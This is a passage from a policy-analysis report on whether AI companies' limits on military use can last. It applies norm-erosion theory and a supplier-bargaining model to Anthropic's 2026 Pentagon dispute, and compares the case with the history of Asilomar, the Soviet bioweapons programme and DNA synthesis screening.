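People can argue about a norm without weakening it. *Things We Lost in the Fire* (Deitelhoff and Zimmermann, 2013) distinguishes disputes over application from disputes over validity. In a dispute over application, people accept the rule but disagree about whether it covers a particular case or what it requires there. These disputes are normal and often make the rule clearer. In a dispute over validity, people question whether anyone should have to follow the rule at all. If that doubt spreads, more people break the rule and fewer object to violations.

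States argued about when the responsibility to protect, a principle about shielding populations from atrocities, applied, and these arguments tended to strengthen it. The dispute over the international ban on commercial whaling also began with when the ban applied, but it turned into one about whether the ban was right, and the ban weakened.

Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and others later tested the distinction on six cases, including torture, privateering and the slave trade. In *International Norm Disputes* (2023), they report that norms usually weaken when challengers attack their core claims, and stay strong when the dispute is about how the norms apply, unless that dispute never ends. In the modern cases, challengers turned against a norm itself when they thought the institutions behind it treated them unfairly. In the two historical cases, the challengers' power mattered more.

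Norms can also disappear with very little argument. Panke and Petersohn (2016), in *Norm challenges and norm death*, find that where no international negotiating system exists, states challenge a norm by breaking it. According to Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's summary, Panke and Petersohn had earlier argued that erosion starts when breaches go unpunished and ends when people no longer call the new practice a breach. Their cases included the norms against mercenaries and unrestricted submarine warfare.

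*Why norms rarely die* disputes that diagnosis. It argues that these norms are still alive, because compliance rises and falls and states change a norm's scope or add exceptions without abandoning it. The disagreement is partly about measurement. In *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations*, Lesch and Zimmermann (2025) point out that scholars reach opposite conclusions because some judge a norm by its legal status, others by compliance, and others by how far states agree on it. For a company's limit on military use, whether the norm still prevents what it was meant to prevent matters more than whether it is technically dead.

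An observer can look for five signs, listed here roughly from the least to the most worrying.

| Sign | In the history of war | What it could look like with an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| **Denial of the act** | Both sides in Syria denied using chemical weapons. | A ministry insists that it did not use the model for surveillance. |
| **Exception** | Iraq accepted the ban on gas but claimed a right to defend its territory. | A company waives a rule for one defence customer. |
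| **Redefinition** | American officials called harsh treatment of prisoners "enhanced interrogation", not torture. | A company keeps its ban on surveillance but narrows what the word covers. |
| **Silence after a breach** | Governments hired armed contractors, and few others called them mercenaries. | A customer breaks the terms, and neither the company nor its rivals object. |
| **Denial of the rule** | Senator Reed argued that a ban on gas was not humane. | Officials say that suppliers should not set such limits at all. |

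Denial of the act comes first because a government that lies about a breach still thinks it has something to hide. Exceptions and redefinitions are harder to interpret. One exception may help a rule survive by making it workable, but a long series of them can leave a rule that no longer restricts anything.

### From states to company policies

A government that gasses civilians can't make the act acceptable by editing a document. A company, by contrast, can delete its own limit and then sell the service it had forbidden, as Google was free to do after it dropped the pledge on weapons from its AI principles in 2025. The sale then breaks no rule in force. Critics can still condemn the deletion, and a company that published its limit has to explain why it changed its mind, but these consequences are much milder than those of breaking a taboo.

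The American officials who hesitated to use atomic weapons in Korea could have ordered an attack themselves. With a supplier's use restriction, the people who hold the norm are different from the people who want to act, so the supplier's staff may find a use shameful while the officers who want it do not. Legro's argument implies that the officers' habits matter more. A company's limit is safer if it matches something officers already believe, such as that a commander should stay responsible for a decision to kill.

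Professional norms carry over better than company policies because they don't depend on one company's board. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) reviews three valuable technologies that people held back from: geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate to limit warming), nuclear power, and trials that infect volunteers to test vaccines. Social norms were a strong restraint, especially when they backed up enforceable rules. For example, a drug company that ignored medical ethics would lose its standing among doctors and also pay a fine.

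The same review shows how fragile a professional taboo can be. Climate scientists avoided research on geoengineering until Paul Crutzen, a prestigious colleague, published a paper on it in 2006. Within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. Korzekwa also doubts that a research taboo would work on AI, because many people have already built careers in it and outsiders may be unable to tell whether a data centre is training a dangerous model or updating a search engine. None of the three technologies had an army as its main customer, and it is often unclear who would have profited from them, so the temptation to develop them may have been weaker than their total value suggests.

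### Which AI limits could harden

On this view, the age and spread of a limit matter more than how firmly a company words its promise. A restriction that one developer adopted a few years ago has little stigma, habit or law behind it, and is likely to give way under sustained pressure. It has a better chance if other developers adopt it, engineers learn it as part of their profession, the armed forces write it into their own training, or a legislature makes it law. The Hague ban suggests that adopting a limit can be worthwhile even when it seems unimportant, because people can later appeal to it as an established rule, though that ban was a treaty and not a company's policy.

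Wording also matters. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann expect fewer disputes over precise rules, and over rules that forbid an action rather than require one. Anthropic's two bans forbid the customer from doing something, but neither is precise. People can argue about how much surveillance is "mass", or how brief a human check can be before a weapon counts as autonomous.

The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" language goes further than a dispute over such terms. The department can make this demand without defending mass surveillance, simply by arguing that a supplier should not set limits beyond the law. That argument challenges the validity of every use restriction at once. It resembles the complaints about unfair institutions that preceded the decline of other norms, and a clearer definition of surveillance would not answer it. A law setting the same limit might, because the limit would then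 come from a legislature and an "any lawful use" clause would no longer override it.

Even a limit that becomes firmly established could have side effects. If people come to regard fully autonomous weapons as shameful, they may stop worrying about systems in which a person has a few seconds to approve each target a model picks.

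## The view that the supplier's bargaining position decides

The Pentagon worked under Anthropic's two bans for about two years, although the bans had no strong stigma or law behind them. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the department granted Anthropic a top-secret clearance while the bans were in force. Officials called Claude "far and away the best" model, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026). In February 2026 Hegseth still praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but he told the company that the department had "many other vendors to choose from" and announced Anthropic's exclusion three days later.

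This sequence fits a third explanation, that a company's limit lasts as long as the military needs the company more than the company needs the military. Military usefulness creates the demand, but whether the limit lasts depends on who else can meet that demand. An army may tolerate a limit it dislikes if only one firm can supply everything else it wants. If a rival can soon replace that firm, the army will be able to get what it wants regardless of the firm's convictions.

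Hegseth's "any lawful use" policy covered every AI contract, so he might have enforced it even against a supplier that was harder to replace. The timing therefore doesn't prove that the supplier's bargaining position decided the outcome.

### What each side can do without the other

The military will put up with a limit if

Q + K > D

where D is the value of the forbidden use, Q is the loss in quality from using the next-best supplier, and K is the cost of switching. The company will keep its limit if

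M > C + R

where M is what the limit is worth to the company, C is the business it loses with the military, and R is whatever other harm the government can do to it. Substitutability lowers Q and K, dependence on government revenue raises C, and the government's power over the company's other customers raises R.

In *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, Toh and Mullins (2026) explain how private firms gained leverage over the American military. During the Second World War, government planners allocated scarce materials and set prices and wages. By the end of the 1970s, the government had begun to outsource technology development, and it gradually lost its own capacity to build weapons and maintain systems. Defence budgets fell after the Cold War, and the industry merged into a few dominant firms.

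The military now licenses most of its AI from companies. Public money paid for the Maven Smart System, a platform that helps officers choose targets, but the data company Palantir owns it and licenses it back to the government. Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its own expertise, starting with control of its data. Contracts could also give the government stronger rights to data and software. A Tech Policy Press analysis of the annual defence policy bill describes such rights as a hedge against dependence, because they make it easier to leave a supplier that performs badly.

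Toh and Mullins show that the military depends on the technology industry, but that doesn't mean it depends on any one company. If several firms can do the work and compete for it, the military can replace any one of them even though it needs them as a group.

### How long switching takes

Replacing Claude was slow. In March the Pentagon told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-June the department had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models and announced that it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider". Vincent (2026) reported that in September officials still expected moving the classified work to take until October. In early October Jeong (2026), citing the BBC, reported in the Korean outlet iNews24 that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, later than planned because the model was built into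 several systems. Three weeks later, Toh and Mullins still thought it unclear whether the department had found an adequate replacement.

The switching cost, K, was therefore high in February and much lower by autumn. A supplier has the most leverage when its product is embedded and no rival is cleared to work on classified networks, but that leverage starts to shrink once the customer decides to leave.

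Anthropic also chose not to use much of this leverage. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Threatening to withdraw Claude immediately would have put more pressure on the Pentagon, but it would also have supported the Pentagon's claim that Anthropic might disrupt military operations.

### Why one willing supplier is enough

The military needs only one supplier to say yes, so a limit binds it only if every able supplier keeps the limit. Suppose that each of n suppliers independently does so with probability 0.9. The probability that all of them do is 0.9 multiplied by itself n times:

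- with four suppliers, 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66;
- with eight suppliers, 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43.

Each company is very reliable in this example, but with eight of them the military will more likely than not find one that agrees.

The number of able suppliers is hard to determine. The Pentagon has agreements with seven companies to bring AI into classified systems, Index.vn reported: Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX. They don't all offer the same thing, since Nvidia mainly sells chips and Amazon Web Services mainly sells cloud computing. For general office work, the department had three rival models on one platform by the end of August, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). Fewer firms can match the best model on difficult tasks, so the number of able suppliers is smaller for demanding work than for routine work.

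Real suppliers are not independent either. They all face the same demand from the Pentagon. Each can see what happened to Anthropic and knows that refusing achieves little once a rival has accepted. They also have financial ties. According to Anthropic's brief, Google and Amazon Web Services each own at least a tenth of its stock, and both have their own agreements for classified work.

Suppliers' limits are more likely to fail together when the government presses every supplier at once. Suppose that in four years out of five nobody presses them, and each of eight suppliers keeps its limit with probability 0.98. In the fifth year the government presses all of them, and the probability drops to 0.58. Each supplier's average is still 0.9. The probability that all eight hold in a given year averages 0.68 over the five years, compared with 0.43 if each supplier's probability were 0.9 every year.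 But in the year of pressure it is only about 0.01. A long quiet period in which every company keeps its promise is therefore weak evidence of how the industry would behave under pressure.

### The contract was a weak lever and exclusion a strong one

Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, or at most $25 million a quarter. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, about 144% more than in the first. First-quarter revenue was therefore about 11.6 / 2.44, or $4.75 billion, and the agreement was worth about half of one per cent of it:

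25 / 4,750 ≈ 0.5%

The agreement had mattered more when Anthropic signed it. The $25 million at stake was 1.8% of the company's $1.4 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2025, but would have been less than 0.2% of its $17 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Because both shares were small, cancelling the agreement was never likely to change the company's mind.

Exclusion threatened to cost Anthropic much more. In March its executives gave the courts estimates of how much the government's actions could cost the company, which The Standard summarised in *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*.

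| What Anthropic could lose | Size |
|---|---|
| The Pentagon agreement | Up to $100 million a year |
| All Pentagon work expected in 2026 | Hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Expected public-sector business in 2026 | More than $500 million in annual recurring revenue |
| Revenue across the whole company in 2026 | "Multiple billions" of dollars |

If "multiple billions" means at least $2 billion, the feared loss was at least twenty times the agreement's yearly value. Anthropic's 2026 revenue would have been about $19 billion at the first quarter's pace, so losing $2 billion would have cut it by more than a tenth.

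Most of the business Anthropic feared losing was with customers outside the Pentagon. On 27 February, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic. The formal designation was narrower, but many large firms do some work for the Pentagon, which took on $415 billion in contract obligations in fiscal 2022, according to a Tech Policy Press article on military AI spending. A bank or drug company with no defence business could also worry about what the government might do next. One financial technology customer cut a $10 million contract to $5 million, and more than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about being associated with it.

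The Pentagon's terms can also spread more gently. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* describes the department as the federal government's biggest technology buyer and says its contract requirements can become de facto rules elsewhere. The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, had already drafted guidance containing "all lawful uses" language.

Anthropic had a reason to put the estimates high, because it was asking a court for urgent relief and had to show serious harm. Its revenue more than doubled in the following quarter, but a judge had blocked the broadest measures on 26 March, so that growth doesn't show that the threat was empty. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that in October the company was still telling investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, or to ask for extra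 contractual protection.

So R put strong pressure on Anthropic and C put little, but Anthropic kept its bans anyway. The bargaining view explains why the Pentagon could use other suppliers better than it explains why Anthropic refused. It can account for the refusal only if Anthropic valued its limits more than the losses it expected, or expected the courts to prevent most of those losses. The company told the court that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose" for which it was founded. Fast growth in its other business made refusing easier to afford.

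### Could suppliers refuse together?

Suppliers would have much more leverage if they all refused the same use. The military would then have to accept the limit, build its own model, or compel someone to supply it. A joint refusal would require the participation of every capable supplier, wording precise enough to show when one had violated the agreement, and a way to detect secret deals, which is difficult when contracts are classified. One firm outside the agreement could undo it, as French physicists undid Szilard's plan in 1939.

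Free-riding makes this harder. Suppose a company values the limit only if it actually restrains the military, and let q be the probability that all the other suppliers hold. Refusing is then worth qM to the company, and it will refuse only if

qM > C + R

If each of four suppliers holds with probability 0.9, the chance q that the other three all hold is 0.9³, or about 0.73. For refusing to be worthwhile, the limit must be worth about 1.4 times what the company would lose by refusing. With eight suppliers, q falls to about 0.48, and the limit must be worth more than twice the loss. Every company may want the restraint but prefer that its rivals take the losses. Those losses are also uneven, because the first company to refuse attracts the punishment and the last gives up the largest contract.

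American antitrust law is another obstacle, because the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrain trade. In 1983 lawyers in Washington, DC, who defended poor clients at public expense refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The city gave in, but in 1990 the Supreme Court ruled the boycott illegal. Good motives are a weak defence, as the court had shown in 1978 when it rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

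AI companies that agreed to refuse a use at any price would have a better antitrust defense, because they would not be trying to raise their fees. A court might then weigh the agreement's effects instead of condemning it automatically, but the companies could not count on winning. The Defense Production Act offers some antitrust protection for voluntary agreements among firms that the government sponsors, but this is little help to companies that want to refuse a government request.

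Some kinds of coordination carry less legal risk. Companies can each announce the same limit without agreeing to do so, and they can lobby together for a law that binds all of them. A law would also solve the free-rider problem, since no supplier could win business by dropping the limit. Employees of different companies can also act together. Staff of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic's request for a stay, while their employers made their own agreements with the Pentagon.

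### Does leverage defeat itself?

One objection to this view is that a supplier that uses its leverage gives the customer a reason to replace it. Before the dispute, the Pentagon could treat its dependence on Claude as a technical matter. Afterwards, its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, concluded that the military could not let one private company set its rules, and the department signed up several rivals. If the objection is right, leverage stops working once a supplier uses it, and the supplier may lose both the limit it was defending and the customer.

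Retaliation also hurts the government. The government spent months replacing a model that its own officials had praised, and its actions alarmed other suppliers. Vincent (2026) describes in DefenseScoop in October a brief in which 17 former officials from both parties warned that the appeals court's ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". Firms that fear such treatment may charge more, or keep their best products out of defence work.

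A supplier can also regain leverage with a better product. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here". In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity abilities, and White House officials were soon discussing how to work with the company. According to news reports cited by the district court, the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun to deploy it. None of this restored the two bans to Pentagon contracts, but it shows the government found it hard to do without a leading developer entirely.

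Publicity makes the problem worse because it can provoke the customer into looking for a replacement. The district court concluded that the government punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, although the appeals court upheld the separate designation. If the district court was right, a company may get better terms by negotiating privately before the military builds the product into its systems. But a limit agreed in private attracts no public support, and other companies cannot adopt it as a standard.

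### Which AI limits have leverage behind them

If the supplier's bargaining position decides whether a limit survives, the limit should last longest when one developer is clearly ahead, the military has already built that developer's model into important systems, and the forbidden use is a small part of what the military wants. The limit should weaken as rivals catch up. It should be weakest where capable models are free to download, because the military can then run a model without any supplier's continuing consent.

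On this view, a start-up that sells mainly to armed forces will give way if the government merely threatens to end its contract. A large commercial developer can afford to lose the contract, but is more exposed to exclusion if many of its customers also work for the government. Courts therefore matter a great deal, because a ruling that the government may only stop buying would deprive it of the stronger threat.

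The clearest evidence against this view would be a case in which the Pentagon badly wanted to use a technology in a way the supplier prohibited, and accepted the limit even though it could easily replace the supplier.

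## Genetic engineering: whether scientists' restraint bound weapons programmes

A supplier can negotiate limits with a military only if the military tries to buy from it. In the mid-1970s, biologists limited their own experiments with recombinant DNA, and no armed force asked them for an exception. The Soviet Union instead set up a secret weapons programme and staffed it with its own biologists. Whether scientists' voluntary limits can constrain such a programme depends on what the rules cover, who funds the research and whether outsiders can see what the laboratories are doing.

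### The moratorium of 1974

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to combine genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, with other DNA and put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned to object. Berg consulted other scientists and then postponed putting the DNA into the bacterium, according to Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), a history by a former director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

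Two years later Herbert Boyer, a biochemist in San Francisco, told a conference about an enzyme that made it easy to join DNA from different organisms. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. The academy turned to Berg, who gathered six colleagues for a day in April 1974. Eleven scientists signed the resulting report, which came out in July. It asked scientists throughout the world to put off two kinds of experiment until they understood the hazards better or could contain them:

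- making new plasmids (small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another) that would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have;
- joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or to the DNA of other viruses.

The report also asked NIH to appoint an advisory committee on recombinant DNA, and called for an international meeting early in 1975.

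*The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) reports that everyone observed the moratorium. It was easy to keep because it covered only particular experiments and lasted only about seven months. The French government's research agency imposed a similar pause through its grants. Under a less prominent agreement, NIH began in the early 1970s to share certain hybrid viruses only with outside researchers who signed a promise to take precautions, but some of them broke it.

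### Matching precautions to hazards

About 150 molecular biologists, some 60 of them from outside the United States, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They discussed two ways to stop a dangerous organism from escaping. Physical containment uses laboratory measures, from careful handling at an open bench to sealed rooms. Biological containment, which the Cambridge biologist Sydney Brenner championed at the meeting, relies on bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), the conference's final report recommended matching both to the hypothetical risk of each experiment.

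The risk was hypothetical because the scientists had stopped the experiments that could have measured it. Their working groups therefore reached different conclusions. One group put "shotgun" experiments, which insert random pieces of an organism's genome into bacteria, in its highest hazard class. It was especially wary of mammalian DNA, which seemed most likely to carry human diseases. Another group thought that most work with animal viruses posed a moderate risk, which existing rules for cancer viruses could handle. Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist, alone dissented, wanting researchers to develop safer carriers for the DNA first. A day later the group moved towards his position.

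On the third evening, lawyers warned the scientists about liability for accidents and told them that the government would want a say. The organisers worked through the night on a statement, and the participants approved it the next morning with four or five hands raised against. One opponent was James Watson, who had signed the call for a moratorium but now wanted research to resume without detailed restrictions. Cobb (2025) argues in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that most of the scientists accepted rules because they feared harsher ones from the federal government.

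### Why weapons stayed off the agenda

The organisers of the Asilomar meeting explicitly excluded military uses, along with the genetic engineering of humans. They knew that many participants were worried about biological warfare but thought the subject would provoke an alarmist reaction, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), which retells Cobb's *Nature* essay *Money and murder* (2025). Their stated reason for excluding military uses was that the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had already dealt with them.

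The historian Susan Wright gives a less charitable reason in an email quoted in Biosafety Now's *Spineless again*. She thinks the conference was meant to support an earlier decision that NIH would develop voluntary safety controls, so the organisers had to keep out fundamental questions about military, industrial and medical uses. Wright is a member of Biosafety Now, a campaign group, but Berg's own account is fairly similar. Blue and Hogan (2024) note in *Getting democracy wrong* that Berg credited the meeting's success to its focus on plausible risks that technical experts could address. They also review critics of the Asilomar model, who object that this focus lets experts decide what the public should be concerned about.

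The discussion also left out commercial interests. A few weeks before the meeting, Berg learned that Stanford and the University of California had applied for a patent on a key technique. He kept quiet because the news would have made the scientists look as if they wanted to end the moratorium for profit.

The narrow agenda was probably necessary to reach an agreement in three and a half days. Molecular biologists could change how their own laboratories worked, but they had no authority over weapons programmes. But it was a mistake to treat the convention as a reason not to worry, because it banned the development and stockpiling of biological weapons without giving anyone the job of checking whether states complied.

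### Whom the 1976 guidelines bound

NIH's new advisory committee met the day after the conference and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal support. NIH's fuller *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines*, issued on 23 June 1976, governed the research it supported. They set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. Researchers could offset weaker containment of one kind with stricter containment of the other. For example, a shotgun experiment with primate DNA required either P3 with EK3 or P4 with EK2.

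An NIH grantee who broke the rules could lose the grant. Scientists with other funding did not have to follow them, though Grace reports that they did so voluntarily. The moratorium had therefore become a set of handling guidelines that a funder enforced. These lasted, and NIH did not relax them substantially until the end of 1978. It later loosened them further as evidence accumulated, without any request from an army.

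The guidelines prohibited a few experiments, including any deliberate release of a recombinant organism into the environment, a ban that would have ruled out testing a weapon in the open air. Most of the rules, though, concerned how to contain an organism in the laboratory and not what it was for, so a scientist could follow them and still be working on a weapon.

### What the Soviet Union built

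The fullest account of the Soviet programme is a history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, based largely on interviews with scientists who had worked in it. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) draws on that history to ask why Soviet leaders expanded the programme just as the United States was closing its own. The scientists were not cleared to know about the leaders' decisions, and the military's files remain secret, so the history is more reliable on what the programme did than on why leaders approved it.

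The Soviet Union had been developing biological weapons since about 1928, using germs found in nature. The push to use genetic engineering came largely from Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who had risen quickly in the Communist Party and was one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the party's ruling body. In 1970 or early 1971, Ovchinnikov reportedly told the party leadership in a memorandum that the country needed the new biology for its weapons. The evidence for the memorandum comes from Vladimir Pasechnik, who defected in 1989 and had heard about it from friends.

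Several scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that Ovchinnikov cared little about weapons and wanted power and money for science. Soviet genetics had fallen far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, who rejected the theory of genes. Ovchinnikov reportedly said that the leadership would not pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support," though the remark may be apocryphal.

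Ovchinnikov's main military ally was Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of biological weapons. Smirnov had to overcome opposition from officers who thought the existing programme achieved little and that nuclear weapons made it unnecessary. In 1971 a secret edict ordered the creation of Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as part of the civilian biotechnology industry. It reported to a directorate of the Ministry of Defence and ran the civilian part of the weapons programme. In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which it was already violating.

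Zilinskas lists fifteen agents that the expanded Soviet programme turned into weapons, including those that cause anthrax, plague, smallpox and Marburg virus disease, and several that attack livestock. Its scientists used genetic engineering to make germs more infectious, more virulent or hardier, and they deliberately made plague bacteria resistant to common antibiotics. The signers of the 1974 report had asked the world's biologists to put off creating new resistance in bacteria because they feared accidentally producing germs like these.

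Five Soviet scientists attended Asilomar, according to the participant list in Fredrickson, although the South Seattle Emerald gives the number as three. Aleksandr Baev, Vladimir Engelhardt and Andrei Mirzabekov came from the Institute of Molecular Biology in Moscow, and Yuri Berlin and Mikhail Kolosov from the Shemyakin Institute of Bioorganic Chemistry. Baev told the final session that the delegation agreed with the consensus.

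Cobb writes that these delegates were involved in the secret programme. The evidence is strongest for the Shemyakin Institute, which Ovchinnikov directed. A later director has said that it was one of five Academy of Sciences institutes with a leading role under secret decrees of 1973, 1981 and 1985, but called the work "biosecurity". It is less clear what each delegate knew or did in February 1975. Soviet molecular biology really was behind, which was the reason for Ovchinnikov's campaign, although the South Seattle Emerald suggests that the delegates were pretending to be backward.

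The world learned of the programme only after Pasechnik defected. Contact between scientists had not exposed it, although the Shemyakin Institute hosted an American delegation for talks on controlling biological weapons in October 1986. Nor had an accident in 1979, when a secret weapons facility released anthrax spores that killed 66 people, according to the Hoover Institution (2025). President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992 and promised Britain and the United States access to the military laboratories, but Russia did not keep the promise. Under Vladimir Putin, officials have gone back to claiming that the work was purely defensive.

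### What the American military accepted

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, more than four years before the moratorium, so the biologists' restraint cannot explain his decision. Scientists had influenced the debate by protesting, and in 1967 thousands signed a petition about the use of chemical weapons against people and crops in Vietnam. Wright (1990), in *Preventing a Biological Arms Race*, considers Nixon's exact reasons obscure but thinks several calculations probably played a part. The weapons had doubtful military value. Giving them up also made a partial concession to critics while letting the United States keep using herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam. Some officials and advisers worried that cheap weapons of mass destruction would help small countries more than a superpower.

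A memorandum issued on the same day as the renunciation limited the programme to defence, but allowed work on the offensive aspects of a germ if this was necessary to decide how to defend against it. As Wright points out, whether research was permissible therefore depended on its motive, not its product, and the same experiment could be legal in one laboratory and illegal in another.

The Department of Defense, like other federal agencies, agreed to follow the NIH guidelines in its own recombinant DNA research. The guidelines barely restricted it, because it had already given up biological weapons and could still develop vaccines and study dangerous germs under suitable containment. Its agreement shows that a military will accept safety rules that don't interfere with its work, but not how it would respond to rules that did.

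In 1982 the biologists Richard Novick, who had chaired a working group at Asilomar, and Richard Goldstein of Harvard Medical School asked NIH's advisory committee to add to its safety rules a ban on using recombinant DNA to make biological weapons. The committee declined on the grounds that the 1972 convention already covered such weapons. Asilomar's organisers had given the same reason for leaving weapons out. The convention still had no inspectors, and the Soviet organisation Biopreparat had existed for about ten years.

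The ban would not have affected the Soviet programme and would have had little direct effect on the Pentagon, which doesn't depend on NIH for money. It might still have been worth adopting, because NIH could have withdrawn funding from an American scientist who did weapons work, and a biologist who refused such work could have cited a rule of the profession as well as a treaty between governments.

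### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that make DNA to order have a voluntary norm of screening orders, which security agencies would like to make stricter. In 2009 several large suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agreed to compare the sequences customers ordered with those of dangerous organisms and to check who the customers were. The US government recommended similar checks in 2010 and advised companies to contact the FBI about suspicious orders, but made neither step compulsory.

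Suppliers' screening of orders for dangerous genetic material still has gaps, even though no army opposes it. Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, with the FBI's approval, and 36 shipped them. Screening costs money and can delay orders, so a firm that skips it can undercut one that does it well. A customer refused by one supplier can also try another. An army can do the same when it is refused, but when customers get around screening, the government is among those who lose.

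The US has moved towards making screening compulsory but has not done so. In 2024 the White House issued a framework that would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screened. As with the NIH guidelines, the government would have used its grants to enforce a private norm. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. In January 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would require the suppliers themselves to screen. Without such a law, a company that sells to private customers can still choose whether to screen.

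Even compulsory screening of DNA orders would do little to constrain a state programme, since a government can buy its own synthesis machines. Screening is aimed at individuals and small groups, who have to order from a supplier.

### Usefulness, stigma and dependence

How useful biological weapons seemed depended on each country's position. The United States was ahead in nuclear and conventional arms and had an interest in keeping war expensive. Nixon gave up weapons that his own officials rated poorly, which fits the view that military usefulness decides whether a state keeps a weapon. Some Soviet officers also rated them poorly, but their government expanded its programme at about the same time. The Soviet General Staff believed it was behind, and a secret weapon offered it a chance to surprise a stronger enemy.

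How useful the weapons seemed also depended on who was making the case. Ovchinnikov and Smirnov told their superiors that the Americans were probably pursuing the same weapons in secret, and Soviet intelligence habitually exaggerated American capabilities. Decades later, it was still unclear how much genetic engineering added. David Baltimore, one of the organisers of Asilomar, told Grace that natural organisms were still more promising as weapons than artificial ones. Glenn Cross and Seth Carus similarly argue that advances in biotechnology do not automatically lead states to start new weapons programmes (summarised in Center for Global Security Research, 2026). In 1970, usefulness alone would have been a poor guide to which superpower would stop.

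The usefulness view's claim about monitoring holds up better. Biopreparat's work looked like ordinary microbiology from outside, and Soviet leaders had a good chance of keeping it secret. The Soviets also had trouble monitoring the United States. In August 1972 a Soviet delegation visited former American weapons laboratories that were being turned over to cancer research, and its leader complained that the visit was superficial. Soviet scientists later had to attend briefings at which the KGB, the security service, falsely told them that the United States still had an offensive programme. They had no way to check this.

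Stigma affected what Soviet leaders said more than what they did. They kept their biological weapons programme more secret than their nuclear weapons because it was about to become illegal, and this secrecy meant the programme could not deter an enemy. Their denials covered a programme that ran for about twenty years, so denial is a mild warning sign only if outsiders can find out the truth. Established institutions had more effect than stigma. After more than forty years of work, the Soviet Union had institutes and a directorate that could lobby for new weapons, while the United States had dismantled much of its own establishment by the mid-1970s.

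The third explanation, bargaining position, best explains who was bound by the scientists' rules. NIH could enforce them because it paid for so much of the research. Soviet biologists also depended on a funder, but theirs wanted weapons. The party had a say in appointments down to laboratory heads, and a scientist who refused weapons work had no other employer to go to. Ovchinnikov did have bargaining power, and he used it to get money for biology in return for weapons.

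The Soviet case fits poorly with all three explanations, which assume that the armed forces want something and the scientists resist. A leading Soviet scientist offered the technology to a military that had partly lost interest. The strength of a professional norm therefore depends on the profession's unity, and Western biologists had no way to discipline Soviet colleagues whose work they could not see. An AI company's use restriction likewise does not affect models that a state trains in secret.

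### The anniversary meeting of 2025

In February 2025 about 300 people met at Asilomar to mark the conference's fiftieth anniversary, and this time the organisers made pathogen research and biological weapons one of the five themes. According to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*, the biologist Yousif Shamoo argued that later revelations that states had defied the convention made a new condemnation necessary. The participants published an "entreaty" against developing, stockpiling or using biological weapons.

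The participants openly addressed biological weapons, which had been left out in 1975, but their entreaty has little force. The organisers published any text that a tenth of the participants, about thirty people, endorsed, and no funder has to make compliance a condition of a grant, as NIH did with the 1975 rules. Cobb, who took part in the debates on biological warfare, reports that there was also little discussion of gain-of-function research, in which virologists study how dangerous a natural virus might become. This was a significant gap, because such research is one of the areas where defensive and offensive work are hardest to tell apart.

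The convention that the first organisers relied on now has 190 member states, according to SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats*. It still has no formal system for checking whether they comply, as Lentzos (2025) pointed out in a *Statement on Biological Weapons* to a United Nations committee eight months after the anniversary meeting.

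## Chemistry: how restraint failed in war and why industry later backed a ban

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has inspectors, unlike the biological convention, and chemical companies helped governments agree on it. Seventy years earlier, much of the same industry had worked to keep the United States out of a weaker treaty. The industry's commercial interests had since changed, so its history helps test whether a norm is more likely to last when the industry it restricts benefits from it.

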